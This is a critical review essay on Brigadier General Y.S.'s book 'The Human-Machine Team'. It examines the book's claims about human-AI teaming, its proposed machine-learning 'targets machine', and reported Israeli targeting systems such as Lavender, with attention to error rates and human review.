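# "The Human-Machine Team" by Brigadier General Y.S.: the book's thesis and how it holds up

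## The book, its author and its intended readers

*The Human-Machine Team* (2021) is a short book about artificial intelligence (AI) and national security by an Israeli intelligence officer who signed it "Brigadier General Y.S." Its thesis is that people and AI systems that learn together can solve security problems that neither can solve alone. A machine can find patterns in more data than any staff could read, while people supply context, ethics and unexpected ideas. Y.S. argues that states must therefore start rebuilding their armies and intelligence agencies now, beginning with how they store and share data.

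Y.S. opens the preface with the case of Robert Bowers, who murdered 11 people in a Pittsburgh synagogue on 27 October 2018, about an hour after announcing on social media that he was "going in". Bowers was on no terrorist watch list. Y.S. imagines what might have stopped him: a sensor that detects an unfamiliar phone in the building, a camera in the car park that recognises his face, and a system that has already connected his posts about Jews and migrants with his firearms licence. Analysts could never have built that profile by hand, he writes, and a machine could not have decided on its own to investigate. The example makes his aim clear, but he picked the clues after the attack, and he does not ask how many harmless people with a gun licence, an angry post and a new phone would have triggered the same alert.

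### The author

Y.S. wrote the book in English during a year of study at the National Defense University in Washington, a US military institution that trains officers and officials from many countries. He explains in the epilogue that his first goal for the year was to improve his English, and that he bought a laptop without Hebrew characters to force himself to use English. The latest works he cites date from February 2019, and the book came out in May 2021, according to the Wikipedia article *Yossi Sariel*, so its account of AI was about two years old when it was published. It covers image recognition, speech-to-text and programs that play chess and Go, but not language models, the systems behind today's chatbots.

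The author's blurb, which the Dutch bookseller Managementboek reproduces, says he commands an elite intelligence unit and won the Israel Defense Prize for an AI-based counter-terrorism project. On 5 April 2024 the Guardian identified him as Yossi Sariel, as Boing Boing's *UK media exposes name of Yossi Sariel, Israeli intelligence chief* (2024) noted the same day. At the time, Sariel commanded Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit, which intercepts and analyses communications.

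Davies and McKernan, in *Identity of IDF intelligence chief is revealed by his e-book's digital trail*, traced the book's Amazon edition to a private Google account in Sariel's name, along with the account's unique ID and links to its maps and calendar profiles. Several sources then confirmed to them that he was the author. There are hints in the book too, since its contact address begins with "Yossi" and one entry in the literature review is a file path from the desktop of a computer user called "yossi". That same week +972 Magazine, in *Lavender the AI machine directing Israel's bombing spree in Gaza*, had confirmed that the author commanded Unit 8200 but withheld his name. He apparently wrote with the army's permission, if an automatic summary of the Guardian's article is accurate.

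Sariel commanded the unit from 2021 to 2024. He announced his resignation in September 2024, eleven months after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. In a statement published in Israel Hayom's *Unit 8200 commander announces resignation* (2024), he wrote that the unit had collected and distributed detailed information about Hamas's plans, but that this information had not overturned the assumptions of the unit or its partners.

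### The readers

In the introduction, Y.S. addresses national leaders, senior officers and high-level managers who want to take their organisations "into the future". He also addresses security officials who want to understand the risks, and anyone else curious about AI. He writes that every country and discipline can apply the book to its own field, such as economics or healthcare.

He never works through a case outside security, though. He mentions civilian products (Facebook's friend suggestions, the navigation app Waze, the smart home) only to explain military proposals, so a hospital director would have to work out alone how to apply his ideas.

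### A generation between paradigms

Y.S. divides history into three revolutions, agricultural, industrial and digital, and argues that the digital one is only now about to accelerate. He counts five changes within it: instant communication, abundant data, the means to store it, fast computing, and AI. In chapter 1 he writes that the idea of a thinking machine is about 70 years old, but that for most of that time the necessary data and computing power did not exist. Much of his later advice follows from this diagnosis, because if a lack of data held AI back, an agency that has not organised its data will get little from AI, whatever software it buys.

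Y.S. describes the present in terms taken from *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) by Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science. In Kuhn's account, scientists work within a shared framework, or paradigm, until the problems it cannot solve build up into a crisis and a rival framework replaces it. Y.S. places his own generation "in between" two paradigms. He reasons that nobody can picture AI in 2040, so leaders should prepare for the next five to ten years and lay the groundwork for whatever comes later. An army in that position has to change while staying ready to fight with its old methods. His example, in chapter 4, is the 2006 war in Lebanon, which began when the Israeli military was halfway through a reorganisation.

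Kuhn is an awkward fit because he wrote about communities of scientists. Y.S. himself also reports that such a crisis usually becomes visible only in retrospect, so it is odd for him to announce one while it is happening. In chapter 7 he asks whether an organisation can transform itself without a crisis and answers that it cannot, but he hopes that the private sector's embarrassing lead in AI will supply enough pressure. Chapter 3 also goes beyond his own horizon, with forecasts for 2035 and 2040. The practical advice hardly depends on Kuhn, but it does depend on the premise that AI improves quickly while large organisations change slowly. The first half of that premise has held up well.

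### What Y.S. means by AI

Machine learning programs draw their rules from examples, whereas older programs followed rules written by a programmer. Y.S. defines machine learning as learning from large amounts of data in order to make predictions. He takes his notion of prediction from *Prediction Machines* (2018), by the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb. The book defines prediction as using information one has to generate information one lacks. Such a prediction can be about the present, such as where a rocket launcher is hidden today.

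Y.S. uses the term "machine learning" loosely. In chapter 1 he credits it with the first defeat of the chess champion Garry Kasparov, but IBM's Deep Blue won mainly by searching through enormous numbers of moves, and its engineers built most of its method for evaluating positions by hand.

Narrow AI performs particular tasks, such as recognising faces or transcribing speech. General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), would match a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. Y.S. also requires general AI to have feelings and grasp context, which puts it further off than a test of performance alone would.

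Y.S. argues that a machine now performs part of human cognition, along with some things no human mind could do, such as weighing thousands of features of a dataset at once. He disagrees both with people who say that AI is only mathematics and nothing has changed, and with people who say that machines will replace human beings. He says a machine cannot feel, judge right and wrong, invent a game like chess, or think in a group with other machines. If a state has to choose between peace and war, he thinks a machine may suggest options but people will decide.

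In practice this puts him much closer to the first camp than he admits. Nearly everything he wants to build is narrow AI, and he disagrees with the sceptics about how much difference it makes once people work alongside it. His list of what machines cannot do has aged worst, because he based it on the systems of 2019. Much of his argument depends on that list, since the case for a team assumes that the machine lacks something only a person can supply. As the list gets shorter, the case has to rely more on other grounds, such as who is responsible for a decision.

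### The nine chapters

Part 1 sets out the idea, starting with the history and definitions in chapter 1. In chapter 2, Y.S. bases his model of how a person and a machine should learn together on havruta, the Jewish practice of studying texts with a partner who challenges you. He calls the result "super-cognition".

Chapter 3, "Deep Defense", is the longest and most concrete. Y.S. starts from Israel's recent wars, which in his view ended without clear victories, partly because opponents such as Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, hide rockets among civilians. He imagines Hezbollah in 2035 with more than 200,000 rockets and 1,000 AI drones. Then he names five "new potentials" that human-machine teams would bring to war:

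- "Targets in context", meaning lists of targets with current information on whether each one is manned and whether the army can strike it without harming civilians.
- A constantly updated picture of the enemy's forces, which he compares to the traffic map in Waze.
- "Smart borders", where software connects cameras, phone sensors and drones along a stretch of frontier and flags anything unusual.
- "Influence in context", meaning messages that suit each audience or individual and reach them through the medium most likely to persuade them.
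- A live picture of one's own forces, since commanders in battle often do not know where their units are or how they will react.

The rest of the chapter is a plan for reforming intelligence work, with three case studies: a "targets machine" that searches many kinds of data for likely military targets, the detection of lone attackers, and the smart border. Y.S. gives the influence proposal very little scrutiny. He quotes the columnist Thomas Friedman's fear that people can no longer agree on basic facts, and in the same passage he tells intelligence agencies that shaping reality is now part of their job.

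Part 2 is about organisations. In chapter 4 Y.S. lists six obstacles inside security establishments, including separate networks, secret data that cannot simply go into a commercial cloud, and a habit of learning only from crises. He adds three difficulties that come from war itself, and ends by asking whether an army should take lives because a machine chose the time and place, a question the chapter does not answer. Chapter 5 introduces FAST (Foundations, Acceleration and Singularity Time), his three-part scheme for bringing AI into an organisation, with China and Russia as examples. In chapter 6 he compares the scheme with American plans from 2019. He admires the Americans' willingness to fail on a small scale, and recommends that they do more to merge secret and public data.

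Part 3 sets out a plan of action. The principles in chapter 7 include working out how different kinds of data relate before organising them, running three or four AI experiments at a time, and paying for them from existing budgets. Chapter 8 describes five projects: data centres, closer ties between government, universities and industry, new units for new tasks, faster automation of selected work, and joint operations across land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. The boldest proposal is a "national data carrier", through which a government would supply data to companies and universities much as it supplies water.

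In Chapter 9, on management, Y.S. recommends his "4 x 4" method, in which managers set goals for the next four days, weeks, months and years and review them all every week. He wants leaders to spend at least 40% of their time on digital change and to use as little hierarchy as they can. He also wants women in 51% of senior posts because he thinks they bring more of a culture of sharing. In the epilogue he predicts a world of rival "data civilizations". A literature review groups his reading by what he used it for.

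### Sources and reception

The book is a manager's programme based on other people's books. In the literature review, Y.S. credits the futurist Ray Kurzweil, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Friedman as inspirations. For facts about AI, he relies on a standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig and on three US government papers: a 2016 White House report, a 2018 Congressional Research Service report and the Pentagon's AI strategy.

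A note in chapter 2 traces the book's central idea, "teaming", to the White House report and two business books from 2018, Thomas Malone's *Superminds* and Paul Daugherty and James Wilson's *Human + Machine*. Y.S.'s adviser in Washington, James Keagle, suggested organising the book around the idea. The source closest to inside material is an October 2018 issue of an Israeli intelligence journal, in which several officers sign with initials.

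Y.S. provides almost no data of his own. He writes in chapter 3 that the human-machine method has helped to prevent "tens" of lone-attacker plots every month. That would be an extraordinary result, but he gives no tally, period or false-alarm rate. He also forecasts, without a source, that machines could take over more than 80% of the work of intelligence linguists within five years. He uses the figure of 20,000 analysts working for 20 million years three times, for breaking the German Enigma code, for profiling Bowers and for finding lone attackers in general. It is a way of saying "impossible" rather than an estimate.

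A note in the book also misstates the Go program AlphaGo's 2016 result against Lee Sedol, giving it three wins out of five instead of four, and the text that circulates online still contains a copy-editor's queries. Secrecy probably explains some of the thin evidence, since an officer in his position could hardly publish results. The book is still much better evidence of what a senior intelligence officer wanted to build than of whether it works.

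The book seems to have drawn little notice in 2021. Journalists took it up in April 2024, during the war in Gaza, when the author's identity was exposed, and they focused on the pages about targets. A scholarly review, Ellison's *Book Review The Human–Machine Team*, appeared in 2026. Bertels, an ordinary reader, gave the book three out of five in *The Human Machine Team*, found it "part fabricated, part copied from other fields", and wished for more concrete examples. The complaint about copying has some basis, since much of the material comes from business books. The Guardian has at least established that a real intelligence commander wrote the book.

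## How a human and a machine are meant to learn together

Y.S. makes his central argument in chapters 1 and 2. He never sets it out formally, but it comes to this:

1. A machine can draw predictions from more data than any staff could read.
2. A machine does not understand context, has no feelings or ethics, and cannot come up with original ideas.
3. People can do all of this, and they can also think in groups, which machines cannot.
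4. So a person and a machine that pass data and ideas back and forth will reach conclusions that neither would reach alone.

Y.S. calls this exchange "synergetic learning" and says it should produce a combined ability he calls "super-cognition". He grants that a pilot and a plane already work as a team, but in his view AI means that both partners now learn. By learning, he means a journey whose end the learner cannot foresee.

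The conclusion does not follow from the premises. Partners with different strengths can do better together than the stronger would alone, but they can also do worse if the weaker one overrules the stronger at the wrong moments. Someone has to know which partner to trust in each case. Y.S. does not explain how they would know, and most of the later evidence concerns that question.

### Havruta and the 24 objections

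Y.S. takes his model of the partnership from a story in the Talmud, the central collection of Jewish law and debate. Rabbi Yohanan, the head of a religious academy, persuades a gangster called Reish Lakish to take up study, and the two learn together for years. When Reish Lakish dies, the academy's smartest student takes his place, and Rabbi Yohanan soon says he wants to die. Reish Lakish used to give him 24 reasons why each new idea was wrong, and the two then had to improve it. The new student gives him 24 reasons why Rabbi Yohanan is right, so they produce no new knowledge.

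This is a good but demanding standard for a human-machine team. The second student is clever and well read, but he is useless because he agrees.

In the book's case studies, though, any objections have to come from the people who check the machine's output. The targets machine suggests places to strike, the system for lone attackers suggests names, and the smart border flags unusual events. If the human plays Reish Lakish, he needs enough time and knowledge to find 24 objections, but Y.S. wants the machine because people are too slow.

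In chapter 3, Y.S. proposes that if an analyst asks who normally sleeps at 11 p.m. but has lately been awake between 1 and 4 a.m., the system should store both the question and the answer as clues for later predictions. The machine does learn from people this way, but only what they already find suspicious. A machine built on the havruta model would do something closer to the opposite and search the data for innocent explanations of what the analyst found suspicious.

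### Kasparov and the computer

Y.S. first illustrates synergetic learning with chess. He imagines Kasparov teaming up with Deep Blue soon after losing to it. He writes that this team would never again lose to a computer, a person or another human-machine team.

Kasparov was never paired with Deep Blue, but in June 1998 he played a six-game match against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in which both men could consult chess programs. The Independent printed the opening game, which Kasparov lost. It reported that each human-machine team won two games, with two drawn, and that Kasparov then won a five-minute play-off. A few weeks earlier he had beaten Topalov 4-0 at fast chess. Six games prove little, but the computers seem to have narrowed the gap between the two men.

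The evidence for Y.S.'s view of teams in general is stronger. Eight "freestyle" chess tournaments between 2005 and 2008 were open to people, programs and "centaurs", the players' name for human-computer teams. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) reports that centaurs consistently took first place, although the programs were already stronger than any human. One winning team, ZackS, had no titled players but finished ahead of the powerful Hydra machines and grandmasters using computers, according to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament*.

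*What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026) reviews research by Krakowski and colleagues (2023) on chess tournaments. Once strong programs entered the game, skill at chess predicted results less well, and skill at choosing, tuning and managing programs began to matter more. Y.S. expects people to contribute context and imagination, but in freestyle chess their contribution seems to have been managing the programs well.

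It is hard to say when the advantage ended. In ChessBase's *Talking modern correspondence chess* (2018), a tournament player still called the centaur the strongest player on the planet, at least where players have days for each move. The gap in strength between human and machine has since become enormous. The Spectator Australia's *Man and machine* (2025) reported that in May 2025 a program beat Hikaru Nakamura, the world number two, 14-2 in online blitz despite starting each game a knight down. Nakamura was playing alone, so the match did not test a team. But Ciancarini and Pareschi argue that with a gap like that, a human who intervenes is much more likely to spoil the machine's move than to improve it.

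Shoresh and Loewenstein tested this with simulated teams. They paired Maia, a program that imitates a strong amateur, with versions of Leela, which learned chess only by playing itself. When the two disagreed on a move, a "manager" program chose between them. Scores are averages over 1,000 games, with a win counted as 1 and a draw as a half. When the partners were roughly equal in strength, Maia alone scored 0.40 and Leela alone 0.35. With a strong chess engine as manager, the team scored about 0.50 at best. With a manager that had learned only from the results of games, without being taught chess, it scored 0.54. With an "oracle" that could simulate how each choice would turn out, it scored 0.80.

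When the researchers used much stronger versions of Leela, the realistic managers no longer produced any gain. The oracle still produced one, mostly by letting the weaker player decide at a few critical moments. So a much weaker partner may still help, but the team has to recognise those moments, and neither chess knowledge nor training was enough to do so.

### What experiments have found

Researchers distinguish between augmentation and synergy, which Y.S. conflates. Let P(H) be the performance of the human alone, P(A) that of the AI alone and P(H+A) that of the team. Augmentation is P(H+A) − P(H), the team's improvement over the unaided human. Synergy, which Y.S. promises, is P(H+A) − max{P(H), P(A)}, the team's improvement over the better of the two working alone. A team can therefore perform much better than the unaided human but still worse than the AI alone.

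The main early test came from Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*. The third author is the Thomas Malone whose *Superminds* Y.S. names as a deep influence. They collected 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that had measured the human alone, the AI alone and the two together, which gave them 370 separate results. They expressed each one as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in units of the spread of scores. Teams beat unaided humans comfortably (g = 0.64). Against the better partner they lost:

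| Experiments | Team compared with its better member (g) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Decisions between fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating open-ended content | +0.19 (not clearly different from zero) |
| Human better than AI alone | +0.46 |
| AI better than human alone | −0.54 |

Two tasks from one experiment show the pattern. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the team 69%. In identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the team 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. If so, the partnership works best on tasks people already do well, which is a difficulty for the book because it is about problems that overwhelm them.

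Y.S. could fairly reply that the review left out tasks that a person or a machine cannot do alone, which are the problems he cares about most. The results also varied widely, and most of the AI systems were older than today's.

Newer evidence does not support his case, however. In October 2026, *AutoAnalysis*, by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, repeated the analysis using only experiments on generative AI, drawn from 420 papers. Teams again did better than humans alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever partner did better alone (g = −0.35, from 171 results). *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a medical experiment by Goh and colleagues (2024) in which doctors using the language model GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, doctors without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%.

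The best defence of the book is that most of the literature seems to have tested human-machine teams without testing synergetic learning. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, found that participants were told whether their answers were right in only 10 of the 74 papers behind the 2024 review. Participants in the other studies had little chance to learn when to trust the machine. When participants got both feedback and explanations from the AI, synergy tended to be positive (g = 0.30), but with explanations alone it was clearly negative (g = −0.31). The positive figure rests on 24 results and could still be zero, and no experiment had deliberately varied the feedback.

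There is also good evidence that people and machines complement each other even when they don't talk. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which mixed groups did better than doctors alone or AI alone, because doctors and AI make different errors, which cancel out when their diagnoses are pooled. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which the correlation between the partners' errors is also a key variable. This supports Y.S.'s belief that people and machines are complementary, but it does not support havruta, since the partners don't have to argue with each other.

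Ryseff (2024), an analyst at the research institute RAND, argues in *Mastering Human-Machine Warfighting Teams* that armies are better served by a model that finds a few roadside bombs nobody else can see than by one that finds many obvious ones. Such a model looks worse when tested alone but adds more to the team. The 2026 review supports this, since teams did better where people and AI handled different parts of a task, though Vaccaro and colleagues treat that result as exploratory. Y.S. divides the work by general qualities, with data for the machine and judgement for the human. Ryseff's test of what a model adds to the team is more useful because a team can measure it.

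### Lone attackers

In chapter 3, Y.S. applies synergetic learning to lone attackers, who use a kitchen knife or the family car after seeing something that inspires them. He describes the autumn of 2015 in Israel, when his colleagues went "from funeral to funeral" and kept finding signs that they might have noticed before the attacks.

Y.S.'s method has four steps. People set the limits of the search and give examples of what past attackers had in common. People and the machine then work out the characteristics of potential attackers together. The machine searches the data and names suspects. Finally, people check the suspects and decide how to act. This is the book's clearest example of ideas passing between people and machine, and the only one for which Y.S. claims a result, preventing "tens" of attacks every month.

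To confirm that, a reviewer would need a dated list of everyone the system named, a record of what officers found when they checked (a weapon, a farewell message, a confession or nothing), and a list of the attackers the system missed. The hardest part is showing that an attack would have happened. Y.S. says that some attackers do not know the day before that they will act, so an arrest a week earlier may or may not have stopped an attack. Comparing similar districts or months with and without the system would help. A fall in attacks would not be enough evidence, since waves of violence also end for other reasons. A judge or parliamentary committee with security clearance could do all this in private.

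An invented example shows why the number of wrong names matters so much. Suppose a system watches 2 million people, of whom 200 will attack. It detects 80% of the attackers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It will name 160 future attackers and about 20,000 harmless people, so fewer than one name in a hundred is right, and it misses the other 40 attackers. The system is accurate by ordinary standards, but attackers are so rare that even a 1% error rate produces far more wrong names than right ones. For half the names to be right, it could wrongly flag only one harmless person in 12,500.

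The phone sensor that Y.S. imagines for the Pittsburgh synagogue has the same weakness on a smaller scale. The congregation was holding a baby-naming that morning, an event that brings guests.

Defenders of such a system would say that the list is only where the checking starts, so nobody has to arrest 20,000 people. It is a much better starting point than the whole population, because a person on it is about 80 times as likely to be an attacker as a person picked at random. If the checkers keep 90% of the real attackers on the list and clear 95% of the harmless people, 144 attackers and about 1,000 others remain, few enough to watch or visit. I find this argument persuasive but limited.

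If each name takes ten hours, the first round of checks would still occupy about 100 people for a year.

The harm to people wrongly listed depends on what "act" means in the fourth step, which Y.S. does not define. It could be a look through a file, months of surveillance, a visit to the family or an arrest. Even in the mildest case, the state searches the private life of someone who has done nothing, usually without that person ever learning of it or being able to answer.

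The checkers also have trouble learning from their work. Berger and colleagues note that people learn well from feedback that is accurate and prompt, and badly when it is noisy or late. Once someone is arrested, nobody can see whether they would have attacked, so nobody learns whether the machine was right. Everyone finds out if officers clear someone who then attacks, but officers who detain someone harmless can count it as a success. Over time, that would push both the people and the machine towards longer lists.

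### Can machines be original, or learn from each other?

The case for a team also depends on Y.S.'s claims that machines could not invent a game like chess and cannot think together.

Both claims were already doubtful when Y.S. made them. In 2007 Ludi, a program by Cameron Browne, designed a board game called Yavalath, which later went on sale. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess in 2017 by playing against itself, without studying human games. Each version played an opponent that exploited its mistakes. This resembles Reish Lakish's 24 objections more closely than anything in Y.S.'s cases does.

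AlphaZero also found ideas that people had missed. Ciancarini and Pareschi describe an experiment in which Schut and colleagues (2025) extracted concepts from the program that were absent from human play and taught them to four elite grandmasters. The grandmasters then did better on positions that used those concepts. The machine supplied the original ideas and the people learned them, which reverses the roles Y.S. gives them. This experiment is better evidence for synergetic learning than his story about Kasparov.

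By 2026, groups of AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) were doing research together. *AutoAnalysis* is an example. Its agents searched the literature, screened 15,495 records, read the promising papers, extracted the numbers and combined them. An agent built on a different family of models then audited samples of the work. People designed the protocol and checked 30 papers at each of three stages. This is close to what an intelligence research department does, and machines made up most of the team. *AutoAnalysis* is better evidence that agents can divide and check work than that they can invent things together, but a flat claim that machines cannot work as a group no longer holds.

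Vaccaro and colleagues warn that models from different families may still make similar errors, so agreement between them does not prove that they are right. People may make different mistakes, which is a better reason to keep them in the team than Y.S.'s list of things machines cannot do. But this only helps if people form their own view before they see the machine's, and in Y.S.'s four steps, the officer who checks a suspect starts with a name the machine has already chosen.

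## The "targets machine": finding military targets with machine learning

The biggest proposal in chapter 3 is aimed at the rocket launchers that Hezbollah hides in Lebanese towns and villages. In the 2006 war Hezbollah fired more than 4,000 rockets into Israel in 33 days, and Y.S. expects thousands a day in the next one. To stop them, the army would have to find tens of thousands of launchers and destroy them without killing the people who live next door.

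He calls people the "bottleneck". A list of 80,000 targets would take thousands of investigators years to prepare, and within weeks or months nobody would know which entries were still valid. Once a war began, no number of staff could find enough new targets each day. The bottleneck also includes approving targets, processing the data, and connecting the "intelligence factory", which produces targets, to the "fire factory", which strikes them.

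With a human-machine team, he imagines 80,000 "targets in context" before a war and 1,500 new ones on every day of it.

These numbers reflect Y.S.'s theory of victory. Y.S. argues that long-range fire, which used to support other forces, is now the main way to win, because an enemy who is worse off each day than the day before will want to stop the war as soon as possible.

The theory assumes that losing targets makes an enemy give in, but an enemy may replace what he loses or decide that surviving is enough. On 23 September 2024 the Israeli military said it had struck about 1,600 targets in Lebanon, close to the book's daily figure, and Lebanon's health ministry counted more than 550 dead. Hezbollah accepted a ceasefire two months later. That fits the theory, but by then Israel had also killed Hezbollah's leader and invaded the south, so it is hard to say how much the number of targets mattered.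 The war in Gaza fits the theory badly. By spring 2024 Israel had dropped more explosives there than the Hiroshima and Nagasaki bombs contained, according to +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*, but apart from a two-month truce, the war went on until October 2025.

### How the machine would work

Y.S. describes the targets machine in a few pages, as a series of steps:

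1. **Data.** The army collects as much as it can about the battlefield and the population, including images, mobile-phone data, phone contacts and social-media connections, and stores it so that a machine can link one item to another.
2. **Model.** Analysts, partly helped by a machine, choose the features that suggest a target. A few are strong and come from secret data that ties information to a place on the map. Hundreds or thousands are weak, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a Hezbollah member, getting a new phone every few months or often changing address. A control group of known targets helps to make the model strong.
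3. **Training.** The builders run the model on the data again and again and correct it, for example if it relies too much on patterns in pictures.
4. **Evaluation.** They test it on data that they did not use in training, and adjust it again.
5. **Prediction.** The machine suggests new places where launchers may be.

This is a fair outline of how people build almost any system that learns to classify things. In chapter 5 he gives the same steps, partly in the same words, for finding computer viruses. He does not explain what is special about launchers.

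The army trains the machine on targets it has already found, so the machine learns what a badly hidden launcher looks like and may do poorly on the well-hidden ones it was built to find. A second problem is that the weak features describe people, while the output is a place. Someone has to decide how suspicion of a man becomes suspicion of a building, and whether that building is his home, his workplace or his brother's flat. Y.S. skips this step, although it largely determines who else is inside when the missile hits.

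### A "70% or 80% match"

For the evaluation, he writes that "usually a 70% or 80% match is good enough". He never says what has to match what.

If he means the share of suggestions that are correct, then 300 to 450 of each day's 1,500 targets are wrong. Over a war as long as the one in 2006, that would be 10,000 to 15,000 places with no launcher, in addition to 16,000 to 24,000 such places on the pre-war list. Some would be empty sheds, but because the machine searches towns, others could have people in them.

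He may instead mean the share of real launchers that the machine finds. That would measure how many launchers it misses, but not how many ordinary houses it flags. Since few houses hide a launcher, wrong suggestions could outnumber right ones, as in the search for lone attackers. A "match" could also be a score for how closely a place resembles known targets, in which case someone would have to check a sample to learn how often the machine is wrong.

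Whether 80% accuracy is good enough depends on how the suggestions are used. Y.S. compares them to Facebook's friend suggestions, but a Facebook user can ignore a wrong one. A list that was 80% right would delight an analyst who had a day to investigate each suggestion, but it should not satisfy a pilot about to strike the targets on it.

Y.S. also misuses the word "hyperparameter". A hyperparameter is a setting that the builders choose before training, such as the number of layers in a neural network or how much the program changes after each mistake. He describes "hyperparameter tuning" as giving more priority to a feature that proves strong in the evaluation, but the program learns the importance of each feature during training. The error matters because he puts this tuning after the test. If the builders adjust a model because of its test results, the test data has become training data,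 and the score will make the machine look better than it is. He does not mention that they would then need fresh data for the final test.

### Every war is different

Y.S. raises the hardest technical objection himself. Machine learning needs thousands of past examples, but each war is a "singular event", and the enemy will try to confuse the machine. He replies in chapter 3 that the data isn't singular even though the war is, so the army should build its models from the data rather than from the characteristics of earlier wars. He seems less sure in chapter 4, where he asks again whether AI can be used in a singular event and leaves the question open.

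His reply is half right. Streets, buildings and phone networks exist before a war, and a machine can learn a lot about them in peacetime. But war changes what the data means. A man who changes his address and phone several times in a quiet year may be hiding. Once bombing starts, ordinary families flee, sleep at relatives' homes and borrow phones, so they show two of the book's own warning signs. The machine would probably make more mistakes just when the army wanted 1,500 targets a day from it, and those mistakes would be hard to check because few people go to inspect a bombed house in enemy territory.

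### Are the decisions mutual?

Y.S. writes that the results would be "mutual decisions" that come from synergetic learning, not "machine decisions". This shared decision-making is the book's main safeguard, so it matters how much time the human partner would have.

Suppose 20 officers work ten-hour shifts reviewing the day's 1,500 targets. If nobody takes a break, one officer can spend 8 minutes on each target. That is enough time to look at a recent image, read the main factors behind the machine's recommendation and see whether there is a school nearby. The officer would mostly be checking for obvious errors, without time to find out who lives in the building or look for an innocent explanation of the phone records.

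Spending an hour on each target would take 150 officers, or 300 if two had to examine each target separately, and an army could find that many. Y.S. says that intelligence agencies employ thousands of linguists and image analysts, and he expects machines to take over much of their work. He never suggests that these people could check targets, though in chapter 8 he asks for new units to produce more targets.

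Y.S. wants to "blast" open bottlenecks, including human approval, but he doesn't notice that approval will always be a bottleneck if the person can really say no. The rejection rate would show whether an army had kept real approval or removed the bottleneck. If 80% of the suggestions are correct, careful officers should reject about 300 a day. If they reject ten, either the machine is far better than its test suggested or the officers are approving suggestions without properly checking them.

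The same 20 officers would have more time before a war. They could get through all 80,000 targets in 400 days, spending an hour on each. But he says the list goes out of date within months, so they would have to keep starting again.

### The promise to civilians

The best argument for targets in context is Y.S.'s promise of "the least possible collateral damage". The promise has some substance, because an army that knows when a house is empty and is willing to wait can destroy a launcher without killing anyone.

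The same information shows when someone is at home. Y.S. wants to know whether a target is manned, but never says whether the army should prefer to strike it when it is occupied or when it is empty. If the machine uses phones to determine who is in a building, it will miss small children, who don't carry them.

The later chapters do not answer the question that closes chapter 4, whether an army should take lives because a machine chose the time and place. Chapter 6 discusses laws and ethics, but its concerns are the threat that data poses to freedom and the risk that China and Russia would sign new rules and ignore them. Chapter 8 returns to targets but does not mention who should approve a strike. The nearest thing to an answer is in chapter 3, where Y.S. says that the human-machine team "helps monitor ethical issues" and refers readers to *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre's book on autonomous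 weapons. His answer is apparently yes, as long as a person takes part, though he doesn't say how large that part must be.

### Lavender and the Gospel

In *Lavender*, published in April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham (2024) described a program that the Israeli army had used in Gaza since October 2023 to mark people as suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. He relied on testimony from six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with such systems during the war. The article opens by discussing *The Human-Machine Team*.

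According to Fortune's (2024) summary of the officers' account, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, and people with high scores became potential targets. At one point the list had as many as 37,000 names. The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, is a separate system that, according to Common Dreams, marks buildings rather than people.

In the early stages of the war, according to the extract in Longreads (2024), officers had sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists without having to examine the raw intelligence or ask why the machine had chosen a name. One officer called himself and his colleagues a "rubber stamp" and said he normally spent about 20 seconds on a target, mainly to make sure it was a man.

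Twenty seconds is far less than the 8 minutes in the invented example. At that speed, one officer could approve the book's 1,500 daily targets in a single shift, and 21 officers could clear 37,000 names in a day. The check would also miss most mistakes, because a man whom Lavender had wrongly marked would pass it.

The officers said the army knew Lavender was only 90% accurate in identifying militants. If that means 90% of the names were correct, about 3,700 of the 37,000 were wrong. The 90% figure is better than the book's 70% or 80%, but it also depends on what counts as a militant. Fortune reports that Lavender's training data included some civil defence workers, and a machine trained on such examples will tend to flag more people like them.

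Fortune could not verify the claims because the officers were anonymous. The Guardian's report that week is not independent confirmation, because Abraham had shared the testimony with the paper. Nover, in *Israel's lethal AI*, and most other coverage relied on these two reports. Still, six people with first-hand experience are a serious source, and they gave details specific enough for the army to disprove if false.

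The military rejected the account, telling the Guardian that it does not use AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must independently examine each target and confirm that it meets the conditions of international law and the army's own rules. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reported that the military confirmed its intelligence officers use AI, and that the disagreement was about human involvement.

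The first part of the denial is hard to believe. In February 2023 the head of Unit 8200's AI centre gave a public talk at Tel Aviv University about a tool that starts with known members of a group and searches for others who resemble them. He said the unit had used it in Gaza in May 2021, and insisted that people make the decisions. The claim about independent examination is harder to judge from outside, but the army could settle it by showing a court or a parliamentary committee how long officers spent on each name and how many they rejected.

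*Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), an analysis on the international law blog Opinio Juris, finds that the two accounts partly agree. It compares the tools to a specialised search engine, which could be a useful start if enough analysts then studied each result. "Data aggregation is not 'analysis'", it adds, so the legal question is what happened after the tools produced their results.

The law of war requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, and to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. It sets no numerical standard for accuracy and no minimum time for checking. But an army that adopts such a long list of targets and decides to work through it so quickly creates its own shortage of time, which answers the argument that 20 seconds per target was all it could spare in the first weeks of a war.

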